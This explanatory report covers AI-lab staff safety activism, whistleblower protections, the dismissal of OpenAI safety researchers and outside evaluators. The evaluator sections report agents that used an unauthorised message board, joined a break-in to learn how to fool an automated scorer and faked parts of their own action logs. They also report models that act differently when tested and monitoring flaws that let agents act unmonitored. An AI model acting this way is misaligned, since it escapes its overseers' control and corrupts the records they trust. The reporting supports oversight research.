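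Peter Wildeford, a policy specialist who had talked to many signatories of the employees' open letter, said that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that the letter's careful wording helped to attract people who disagreed about how soon a slowdown would be necessary.

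A copy of the public list by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatures from the first day, 267 of them anonymous. Mowshowitz reproduces estimates, based on slightly later counts and on LinkedIn figures, of the share of each workforce that signed:

| Company | Signatures in the copied list | Estimated share of workforce |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 3.3% |
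| Google | 191 | 1.9% of Google DeepMind |
| Meta | 62 | No estimate |

The total had reached 1,324 by early August, according to the programmer Simon Willison. Mowshowitz pointed out that SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's xAI, was missing.

The letter is hard to describe as pressure on executives, because several of them signed it, including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Gold's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter almost immediately, while Meta declined to comment to CNN. The signatories asked their employers for nothing and didn't threaten to act if their employers ignored them.

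The letter was still useful to employees who wanted more. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at another developer, wrote beside his signature that it established "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. A researcher at OpenAI could now see that hundreds of people at Anthropic shared her worry, and could see most of their names. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing mechanisms for coordination voluntarily, before the government got involved.

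### Coxon's resignation and the September statements

Jacob Coxon had signed the letter as an Anthropic researcher. On 8 September he resigned in a public post, writing that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that he had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic. The post had more than 115 million views by the next day.

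Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving after four months, because employees have to stay six months before they own any, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). He still owned shares in OpenAI. He did not accuse Anthropic of a specific breach and said he hadn't seen it compromise safety to beat its rivals, but he feared that competition would lead it to cut corners later.

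He also urged other employees to reconsider their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms 'gambling with our lives'* (2026). His exit made those who stayed at Anthropic more outspoken, although by Hirschman's reasoning it should have weakened complaints inside the company. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher still at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. Researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind also spoke publicly. According to The Irish Times, six employees told The New York Times that some colleagues were urging top executives to pause development.

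Two days after the resignation, Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". Mishkin asked people thinking of leaving to consider how they could use their leverage by staying. By November the coalition was supporting interested employees and looking into other forms of organisation, according to Astral Codex Ten. The coalition has not publicly claimed credit for changing a decision about a model.

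Executives responded within the week. Altman told employees at a meeting that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. On 12 September Amodei published an essay arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly. Altman and Musk quickly agreed, and Hassabis backed the effort. OpenAI and Anthropic also promised to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with access similar to an employee's.

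The timing suggests that Coxon and his colleagues influenced these statements, but the executives had already been moving toward these positions. Anthropic had called on 4 June for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, and Altman had said in July that the world might have to pace AI development. The resignation probably affected how bluntly they spoke that week more than what they believed.

### What the companies did

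OpenAI first responded to the summer's events by pausing training. The letter can't have caused this, because by the day the letter came out, Altman had already said that the Hugging Face break-in had forced the pause. Nolan reports that OpenAI had also shut down and encrypted an unreleased model involved in the attack. OpenAI later resumed training, and it began releasing Astra about five weeks after endorsing the letter. This did not contradict the letter, which had not asked companies for restraint, but it shows how little the endorsement required of OpenAI.

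The most plausible example of staff pressure changing a decision came in the autumn. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, Amodei confirmed on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks and pushed back its release schedule. Some Anthropic employees had been asking for more drastic steps. But Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that the company delayed training to strengthen security, and the incidents alone might have justified that. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

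Employees can claim more credit for OpenAI's political positions. Brockman dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. OpenAI also backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, very late, an auditing bill in California, though supporting a bill is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than delaying a model. Employees told Curi that they had helped to bring about the company's friendlier attitude to regulation, but OpenAI said its positions depended mainly on how quickly its technology was advancing. Executives were also adapting to public hostility towards AI, so both accounts may be partly true.

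The American government had passed no new law by early December, although the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September. Anthropic had circulated a draft federal bill that would give the government a rather weak power to halt training. Under the draft, Wiblin reports, only the Commerce Secretary could ask for a halt, a single court would decide, and each order would expire after 45 days. Wiblin also thinks Anthropic meant to take the power to halt a model away from the states. After heavy criticism, the company promised to revise the provisions on state law, but it apparently did not promise to let states stop training. On 30 November, Amodei suggested that the government should have authority to block training or releases.

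OpenAI's July pause is the closest thing to an incident without staff pressure. It followed a break-in and preceded the public campaign, which suggests that a serious incident can be enough on its own. No case from 2026 shows staff pressure alone stopping a training run. But the two causes are hard to separate, because incidents change what employees think. Nine people told The New York Times that staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had gathered after the break-in to discuss what to do. Those staff may have argued for caution in private before anyone signed anything.

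### Which demands succeed, and for how long?

The number of signatures is a poor guide to the outcome, as rough estimates of each group's share of the workforce show:

| Demand | Share who signed | What they could do if refused | Cost of agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google should drop Maven (2018) | About 5% | Resign in small numbers | Low |
| OpenAI's board should reinstate Altman (2023) | About 91% | Leave together for Microsoft | The directors' seats |
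| Google should refuse classified work (2026) | About 0.3% | Resign in small numbers | High |
| Washington should develop ways to pace AI (2026) | About 4% across three developers | They made no threat | Low for the companies |

Google's employees won in 2018 although only about one in twenty signed, because they asked for something specific that the company could do alone and without much loss. OpenAI's employees asked for something much larger and also won, but most of the company's leaders supported them and another employer was ready to hire them. No group has yet won a costly safety measure that a company's executives were united against.

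The researcher who wants a two-month delay for the hospitals therefore has a difficult case. The delay might cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and a competitor could release a similar model in the meantime. Her chances would improve if she asked before the company announced a release date, and if the team that tests the model's safeguards refused to approve the model without the delay. Executives who already had doubts could then cite the team's objection to support their position.

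If she succeeded, her gain would last longer than the Maven pledge, because nobody can take back the two months once the hospitals have had them. A promise about future models depends on the company's willingness to keep it, and Google kept its pledge only until it wanted the work. Altman's return has lasted because it put him back in charge, but it gave his employees no right to be heard in the next dispute. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni, whom it accused of mishandling sensitive information.

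Employees may not have this leverage for long. Claude already wrote more than 80% of Anthropic's code by June 2026, and Lovely points out that researchers who succeed in automating their own work will lose their bargaining power before everyone else. According to Astral Codex Ten, this could begin as early as 2027. It urges employees to use their position now to get commitments with deadlines, such as a date for hiring the embedded evaluators.

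## What protects employees who raise safety concerns?

The researcher who wants two more months for the hospitals could be overruled and also lose her job. In nearly every American state, including California, an employer can dismiss someone without giving a reason. Whistleblower laws make exceptions, but most of these laws are meant for people who report fraud, theft or other illegal conduct.

Suppose an employee's company plans to release a model next month. The model has passed its tests, the executives have told the truth about it, and no law forbids the release. She still expects someone to use the model to shut down hospital computers, and she thinks patients will die.

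### A danger that breaks no law

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of a law or regulation. The federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects people who report fraud against shareholders at listed companies. Neither law does much for an employee whose complaint is that the company has used bad judgement. For example, an employee who believes a model puts hospitals at risk could report a misleading statement if executives had told investors there was no such risk, but she would have nothing to report if they had never mentioned hospitals.

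Trade secrets law has a similar gap. A federal statute lets employees disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only in order to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An employee who shows confidential test results to an official only because the results frighten her may not be protected.

Some of what insiders know falls into this gap. In a 2024 letter to Sam Altman, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan recalled that Microsoft had tested its Bing search engine in India in 2022 with an unreleased version of GPT-4, before OpenAI's safety board approved it. Microsoft denied this until a former OpenAI employee disclosed it. Skipping an internal board was a serious lapse, but it probably broke no law.

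### OpenAI's exit agreements

Leaving a company normally makes it easier to criticise, but in May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI was asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, meaning the stake in the company they had already earned. The agreement also barred anyone who signed it from mentioning it.

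Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left that April, refused to sign. He said he had given up his equity to stay free to criticise the company, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. He later said the equity was worth about 85% of his family's net worth.

Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the clause. Vox then published company documents from 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take it back. He may have signed them without reading closely. On 23 May, less than a week after the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity, and it released most of them from the promise not to criticise it. The publicity almost certainly caused this, since no other change that week would explain why the company dropped terms it had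 used for years.

Two months later, whistleblowers told the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's severance and confidentiality agreements were illegally restrictive. Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024) reports that Senator Chuck Grassley raised the issue in a letter to the company. He also cited employees' concerns that OpenAI had rushed safety tests of its GPT-4o model to meet a release date. OpenAI denied cutting corners. Employees could complain to the commission about the contracts because a securities rule forbids companies from obstructing reports to it, but no comparable rule covered rushed tests. Five other senators, led by Brian Schatz, asked OpenAI how it was checking its progress on its safety promises, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers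 from OpenAI*.

### What "Right to Warn" asked for

On 4 June 2024 thirteen people, most of them current or former OpenAI employees, published a letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that whistleblower laws deal with illegal conduct, while many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. The letter, which The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough* covered, asked AI companies to make four commitments:

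1. Companies should not use contracts to stop people criticising them over risks, or take away their vested equity for doing so.
2. They should give current and former employees an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
3. They should support open criticism and let staff raise concerns publicly, as long as staff protect trade secrets.
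4. They should not punish people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

OpenAI had largely conceded the first point. The fourth is the most contentious, because each employee would decide for herself when the other channels had failed. A company would find it hard to plan for such disclosures, and its competitors would read whatever she published. But without a threat like this, a company loses little by ignoring an internal report.

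### California's SB 53, step by step

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, was the first American law to specifically protect employees who warn about catastrophic AI risk. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Some duties apply only to "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

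The researcher first has to be a covered employee, meaning that her job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. She qualifies if she tests the model's safeguards, but an engineer who trains the model and notices the same danger probably doesn't.

She must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

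Her fear about the hospitals might not meet this test. An attack on a hospital network would count if an AI agent carried it out on its own and killed 60 patients, but probably not if a criminal gang directed the model at every step, however many patients died. Thirty separate attacks that each killed two people might not count either.

The law also protects her if she reports that the company has broken SB 53 itself. Large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it, so a promise in that framework is legally binding until the company amends it. In February 2026, a watchdog accused OpenAI of such a violation over its release of GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI denied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The engineer who isn't a covered employee could report such a violation too, since section 1102.5 protects anyone who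 reports a violation of law.

The researcher may take her report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. The law doesn't protect her if she goes to a journalist, an outside safety group or the hospital.

Large developers must also offer covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns. The company must give an employee who uses it monthly updates on its investigation and what it has done. It must also share reports with its officers and directors at least every quarter, except any she accuses. The company must therefore answer to her, which is more than most stakeholders get, but it doesn't have to delay the release. If the release moved as fast as Astra's, the model she reported might be on sale before she received her first update. In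 a small team, her colleagues might also guess who had written the report.

An employee can sue if the company punishes her for reporting a safety concern. She must first show that her report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge can grant temporary relief during the case, such as an order keeping her in her job, and can make the company pay her lawyers if she wins. From 2027 the attorney general must publish an anonymised summary of the reports received.

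### Would Europe or Washington protect her better?

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a reckless release can itself break the law. The AI Office, which enforces these rules, opened a confidential reporting channel in November 2025 and accepts anonymous reports. Explicit protection against retaliation for reporting breaches of the Act took effect in August 2026. A researcher in San Francisco could use the channel, but European employment protections would probably not cover a job governed by Californian law.

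Grassley and senators of both parties introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. Congress had not passed it by early December 2026.

| | SB 53 | EU rules | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | In force | A bill |
| Who has protection | Employees with safety duties | Employees, contractors and others with a work connection | Employees and contractors |
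| What they can report | Catastrophic dangers and breaches of SB 53 | Breaches of the AI Act | Breaches of federal law, security flaws, and failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger |
| Who can receive a report | Attorney general, federal authorities, people inside the company | The AI Office, national authorities and employers; the public in limited cases | Regulators, Congress, people inside the company |

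The federal bill fits the hospital case best. It requires neither a broken law nor 50 victims, and it would prevent employers from making staff sign these rights away. Federal law could also weaken existing protections. Anthropic's draft bill would stop states from requiring developers to publish safety plans or report incidents, according to Wiblin, though the company has promised to revise the bill's provisions on state law. SB 53's ban on retaliation might survive the bill as drafted, but employees would have fewer violations to report.

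### What companies promise their staff

OpenAI published its internal policy on raising concerns in October 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements. The policy forbids retaliation for reports made in good faith, provides an anonymous hotline and recognises employees' right to go to government agencies. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that OpenAI was the only one of seven developers that had published its full policy. That count is more than a year old, but SB 53 requires the others to tell covered employees their rights and does not require them to publish their procedures.

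Anthropic had also used agreements that restricted criticism, and in July 2024 it said it would not enforce them against people raising safety concerns. In an updated version of its Responsible Scaling Policy later that year, it promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy, protection from retaliation, and a way to take some complaints to the board.

These promises cover reports through approved channels much better than they cover conversations with outside experts, which safety researchers often have as part of their job.

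### Why did OpenAI dismiss three safety researchers?

Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni worked at OpenAI on chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour. Jasmine Wang co-led work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. In the summer of 2026, Balesni and others proposed that AI companies agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't read.

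Balesni says he discussed the proposal with a director and a senior executive (*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times). He says he also sent a version without company secrets to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, and that OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, an outside group investigating the Hugging Face break-in, and Greenblatt was helping METR with that investigation.

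On 1 September The Information reported that Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI looked for the source of the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to disappear. About a week later the company called the three into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the dismissals to 1 October.

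OpenAI says the researchers it dismissed broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, an NPR report on KJZZ, the company says each of them violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with outside evaluators. In the 9 October statement that Financial Express reproduces, OpenAI's research leaders alleged "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers' letter described, and denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. The company also said it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

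The researchers say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company and never received a written explanation. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes Korbak, who wrote that OpenAI told him he was losing his job over how he communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job". He believes he was really fired for warning that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni calls the dismissals a pretext. In a public post that KJZZ quotes, he wrote that OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups, implying that he had leaked its intellectual property.

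OpenAI told Wang that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says the company had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She also says that when she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes. OpenAI has since said it had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what the company thinks she did wrong.

In their letter to three of OpenAI's safety bodies, Korbak and colleagues also denied being The Information's source. They mentioned rumours about a board-level memo that somebody had shared, and said nobody at OpenAI had ever asked them about it. They asked the company to go ahead with its plan for embedded evaluators, keep its models' reasoning readable, and clarify how employees may work with outside safety groups. The research leaders agreed about readable reasoning and outside evaluators, but did not explain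 how the dismissals followed from any written rule.

The order of events partly supports OpenAI, since all three had argued for more caution for some time without losing their jobs, and the phone checks came after a leak. But a leak inquiry can give a company an excuse to remove critics. OpenAI may have found real breaches of policy and punished them more harshly because of who committed them. The investigation file might settle this, but OpenAI has not published it.

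### How would SB 53 apply to the dismissals?

OpenAI is a large developer under SB 53, so the law applies to it. Whether the law protects the three is much less certain:

| SB 53's test | What is public | What is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Did they have safety duties? | Probably all three did | Their formal responsibilities |
| Did they report to someone the law lists? | They raised concerns internally, some of them with senior people; METR and Greenblatt don't count | Whether any of them contacted a state or federal authority |
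| Did they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53? | They warned that less readable models would be harder to control | Whether they identified a specific danger or violation |
| Did a protected report contribute to the dismissal? | Korbak believes his warnings did; OpenAI denies it | What the decision-makers wrote to one another |
| Would OpenAI have dismissed them anyway? | It alleges repeated policy violations | What they shared, which rules they broke, and whether others did the same and kept their jobs |

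If OpenAI dismissed Korbak only for how he talked to METR, SB 53 probably doesn't protect him, even though OpenAI had assigned him to work with METR. The law may protect him if his warnings to managers contributed to the dismissal, so a court would have to look closely at OpenAI's motives.

Whether a warning would pass the third test is hard to predict. A warning that models in general are becoming less readable may be too broad to count as a "specific and substantial danger", but one that a named model could hide an attack on outside systems would be much stronger, particularly after the Hugging Face break-in.

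### What have lawmakers and courts done since?

On the day the news broke, Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, said it "looks like they're firing whistleblowers" (Common Dreams, *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*). On 29 October he and 19 other House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to dismiss employees who share safety information. They also asked what the three had shared and with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups or oversight bodies.

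The Democrats' letter also says that two employees had warned executives months before the break-in that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, adds that OpenAI did not mention these warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Casar in August. If this account is right, the employees raised their concerns internally without success. The lawmakers wanted answers by 13 November, but no reply has become public. Their party was in the minority in the House, so they could not issue subpoenas by themselves.

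California's attorney general sued OpenAI three days after that deadline. The suit is about the company's agents and safety claims, and neither of the two laws named on the first page of the complaint deals with retaliation. But the attorney general's office quotes current and former OpenAI employees who warned of "a meaningful risk" that AI progress leads to irreversible loss of control. Employees who speak publicly can therefore help a state's case without being parties to it.

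No court has ruled on the dismissals, and the closest case involves another developer. Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports that Devin Kim, an engineer, is suing Elon Musk's xAI. He says he complained repeatedly that the company was neglecting safety, and that xAI fired him shortly before he was to present his concerns to its leaders. BAM Law's *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns* describes him as one of xAI's earliest hires. He lost his job in September 2025, before SB 53 took effect, so his case will mostly test older law.

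### Can staff talk to outside experts without giving away secrets?

AI developers have good reason to guard their designs, because a rival or foreign government that learned how a new model works could copy it, perhaps with weaker safeguards. In October 2026 federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Some employees had warned executives and the board for years that outsiders could obtain sensitive information fairly easily, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*.

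An employee who wants an outside opinion has to reveal something, and even a well-meaning researcher can misjudge which details are harmless. Disappearing messages make it harder to check what was revealed. Korbak calls them basic good security practice, and they do protect a conversation if someone steals a phone, but they also destroy the record that could have cleared him.

But if companies permit only conversations they have approved, they decide which warnings reach outsiders. As *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) puts it, the dismissals show that AI labs alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. Korbak told the Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid both to talk to third parties and to raise concerns. No independent survey has tested this, but the dismissals would make many people afraid to do either, even if OpenAI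 had good grounds for them.

SB 53 avoids the conflict by sending reports to public authorities, which can usually keep them confidential. However, the attorney general's staff may not be able to tell whether a change in a model's reasoning is dangerous. METR's researchers probably could, but the law doesn't protect an employee who asks them. For this reason, "Right to Warn" had asked for a way to raise concerns with an independent organisation that has relevant expertise.

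OpenAI has kept its ties with METR, which the three feared it might cut. On 16 November it signed agreements with METR and three other assessors, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi. OpenAI's employees can talk to the assessors, but one of them, Apollo Research, can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. An employee could therefore warn an expert without the public learning of the warning.

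A written rule on what staff may share would help. Anthropic tells its employees to share information with METR except in certain categories, including model architectures (the models' internal designs). Under such a rule, employees know what they may share, and the company keeps its most valuable secrets. But Balesni was worried about architectures. Anthropic's rule would have let him tell METR that a model's reasoning was becoming harder to read, but not which design change was responsible.

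## What do outside evaluators add?

Even if OpenAI gave the hospital full access to its next model, the hospital's head of computer security would probably not know how to evaluate it. She knows her own network, but she has never tested an advanced AI model, and some models behave better when they detect a test. She needs someone to examine the model on her behalf. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), the nonprofit that Korbak dealt with before OpenAI dismissed him, is one of several groups that do this work.

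### From access to a public report

An evaluator first has to persuade a developer to give it access. It then tests the model or reviews the developer's own evidence. For example, to find out whether a model endangers hospitals, it could have the model attack a copy of a hospital's network and count how often the attack succeeds, or it could check the developer's account of such a test for mistakes. The evaluator reports to the developer, which can correct errors and fix flaws before criminals hear about them. It also reports to the public if its agreement with the developer allows.

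Patients are safer when the developer repairs a flaw, even if nobody outside the company learns why. But the hospital needs a published report to act on its own, by replacing a vulnerable system or sending the report to the attorney general.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came out of a pilot of this kind. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models so it could assess the risk that AI agents inside these companies would work against their developers' intentions.

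### What makes an evaluator independent?

An evaluator that depends on a developer for income has a reason to judge it leniently. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, accepts no payment for the assessment it has agreed to do at OpenAI, though OpenAI covers the cost of computing. Anthropic pays its evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. It also cites an open letter from a group of evaluators, who argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Anthropic's criteria, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), include holding no equity in the company under evaluation. Accenture is so big that Anthropic's fees are probably a small part of its income, but the people who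 run the joint business may still want to keep Anthropic happy.

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do damage while the company is still developing it, as happened at Hugging Face. Late testing also leaves little room to delay the release. An evaluator who arrived in the week before Astra's release could have done little more than check the company's results.

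Outside evaluators also learn more when they have deeper access. An evaluator who can only send a model questions sees roughly what a customer sees. If she can read the model's reasoning, she may learn why it did something, and training records may show where the behaviour came from. Staff can tell her whether a safeguard works as well in practice as the documents describe.

Control over publication may be the hardest term to negotiate. In summer 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to look for weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators had no independent right to disclose the redactions.

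Evaluators also need to be free to criticise. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI automating research, and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR published both that review and an updated one that anticipated changes to the report. The criticism evidently didn't end the relationship, since Anthropic gave METR much deeper access a few months later.

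### The review of the Hugging Face break-in

The best-documented outside review of an AI incident concerns the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to study how its agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices. The investigators had planned for two, but OpenAI invited them back twice to examine more data after they found gaps.

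OpenAI gave the evaluators about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had used without permission. The evaluators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment, but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to an OpenAI model for their analysis. They could not question the main model behind the attack or search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for any further records.

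OpenAI set the dates, and the two sides agreed on seven questions about what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. The investigators could not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, how far the security breach extended, whether the planned repairs would work, or earlier episodes in training, going back to May. The hospital would care most about these excluded questions because it wants to know whether this could happen again. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should trace such behaviour to its causes in training and check the developer's remedies, which could take weeks or months.

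OpenAI had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. The investigators say their report flags every redaction that was important to their conclusions. One flagged passage concerns how OpenAI trained and used the main model. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators changed some of the emphasis and tone in response.

The public already knew about the message board because OpenAI had described it at a conference on 5 August (Fortune, 2026). The review, published three weeks later, added an independent account of the scale. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The review also gave a different account of their motive. The agents seemed more interested in learning how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it, than in stealing the answers.

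A third finding, which may matter most in the long run, is that agents had successfully faked part of the record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts. The cases the investigators found were small and obvious tests, but developers rely on such records to notice when a model misbehaves. OpenAI published its own report on the same day, so we can't always tell who would have disclosed a given detail first. The outside report quoted the agents' reasoning at length, while OpenAI's quoted very little of it.

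Wijk and colleagues were unusually frank about possible flaws in their work. Many transcripts were far too long for a person to read, so they had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the analysis. Copies of the same model made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. They caught it making errors and too readily believing what other agents said about themselves, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them. They also estimated that they were missing nearly a tenth of the agents' activity on the message board. But without AI help, they could not have done the investigation in the time they had.

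### Did the reviews change anything at OpenAI?

After the break-in, OpenAI promised tighter limits on network access during tests, isolation of risky projects and closer monitoring of models' reasoning, CyberScoop reports. Staff are to get an alert within 30 minutes of a problem, and the work will pause automatically if nobody resolves it. The company also decided to run its safety benchmarks on models it doesn't plan to release, which makes sense because the main model in the attack was one of these.

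The review probably did not cause these changes, since a break-in at another company was reason enough to tighten controls. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 July that the outside assessment would inform its technical report, so the investigators probably improved the company's understanding of what had happened. But they did not assess the planned changes, and they had not seen OpenAI's report before it came out.

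The separate exercise on OpenAI's monitoring system is better evidence that evaluators can bring about changes. METR and Redwood found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had since patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards. It probably would not have fixed flaws it didn't know about, so the evaluators deserve much of the credit. However, they had not verified the repairs when they published their summary in October, so the hospital has only OpenAI's word that the repairs work.

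### What became of the September pledges?

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, and Altman spoke of "employee-like access". Embedding is attractive because someone who works inside a company for months may notice things nobody would think to tell a visitor.

Anthropic moved first. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that by 15 October six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both companies wanted considerable control over what evaluators published.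 One of its sources said Anthropic had recently become more open in the talks but didn't say why.

METR's first publication under the new arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR could disclose the redactions and describe the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, so readers know that a lot is missing. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and other experts can't check whether they would have chosen the same one as METR.

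OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November. Their arrangements differ a good deal from METR's at Anthropic, and from one another:

| Evaluator and developer | What it examines | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six staff, close to employee level | Yes, with narrow redactions it may challenge publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Narrow | Only with Anthropic's approval |
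| Accenture at Anthropic | Model behaviour and resistance to attack | More limited than METR's | More limited than METR's |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers | Six staff for four months, with agreed models and employees | Two reports, after redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run, and monitoring | Saved versions of the model and records from the run | Yes, after redactions |
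| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks with a handful of models | Yes, after redactions, but nothing on unreleased models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Embedded researchers | Some findings; it works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

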